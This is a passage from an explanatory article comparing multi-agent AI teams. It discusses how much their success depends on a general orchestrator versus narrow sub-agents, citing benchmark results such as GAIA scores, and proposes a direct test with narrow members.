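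On GAIA, the sub-agents contributed mainly by giving the orchestrator access to information. Removing the web searcher lowered the score from 23% to 13%, and removing the file reader lowered it to 16%. When the orchestrator could reason, the size of the sub-agents made little difference. Teams with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6%. When the orchestrator could not reason, they scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Letting the sub-agents reason instead of the orchestrator raised the score with 8-billion-parameter sub-agents only to 15.8%.

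Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such a team more than the members that carry out the plan. The researchers from Google and MIT found the opposite when they mixed strong and weak models in orchestrated teams. On web research, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents beat a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents by two to five points for all three companies' models. The difference may lie in how much each orchestrator delegated, since members need more ability when the orchestrator specifies less. The small sub-agents in Żywot and colleagues' study answered one narrow request at a time, while those in the mixed teams carried out several research steps on their own and had to decide what to look for.

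### What changes when the members are truly narrow

A sub-agent with 1.7 billion parameters and one tool is weak, but it is less narrow than a loan calculator because it can read any request written in English. Its results suggest that a team member needs little general ability if the requests it receives are short and complete. That is encouraging for collections of narrow systems, but something else has to write those requests. In Żywot and colleagues' experiment, a general model wrote them, and most of the team's success depended on it.

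One GAIA question asked what a character says in an online video, and the team had no sub-agent that could watch videos. Without reasoning, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times and ran out of turns. With reasoning, it noticed that the tool was missing, searched the web for the line and found it. This is a small version of the problem with the protected bats, since no part of the team covered the task. A fixed dispatcher couldn't have recognised the gap and found another route.

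The gains in AgentRadio relied on general ability in every agent, not just the planner. An agent had to recognize that a setting it found while working on its own question would help another agent with a different one. A program that only reads log files would have no representation of the other agent's question. Faster messages would therefore help a collection of narrow systems less, unless its designers had specified in advance which findings each part should send to which others.

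The cost figures are just as hard to apply to narrow programs. Sub-agents in the Vals AI test were expensive because each had to read the specification repeatedly, but a yield predictor needs only a few numbers. A collection of narrow programs could therefore be far cheaper than any of these teams. It could also be more accurate at individual steps, as a chess engine is at choosing moves, an advantage that no team in the experiments had.

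The losses on the planning tasks are the most likely to carry over to teams of narrow systems, since the steps have to be done in order whatever the members know. Narrow members might even make the losses worse, because they have to pass other members the steps that a general agent could do itself.

A direct test would replace each general member of the team with a system trained only for its own part of the work, keeping the orchestrator and total budget the same, to measure the effect of narrow members. It would also include some tasks that no part covers. A further run would replace the general orchestrator with a fixed dispatcher to measure how much of the collection's ability came from that one general system.
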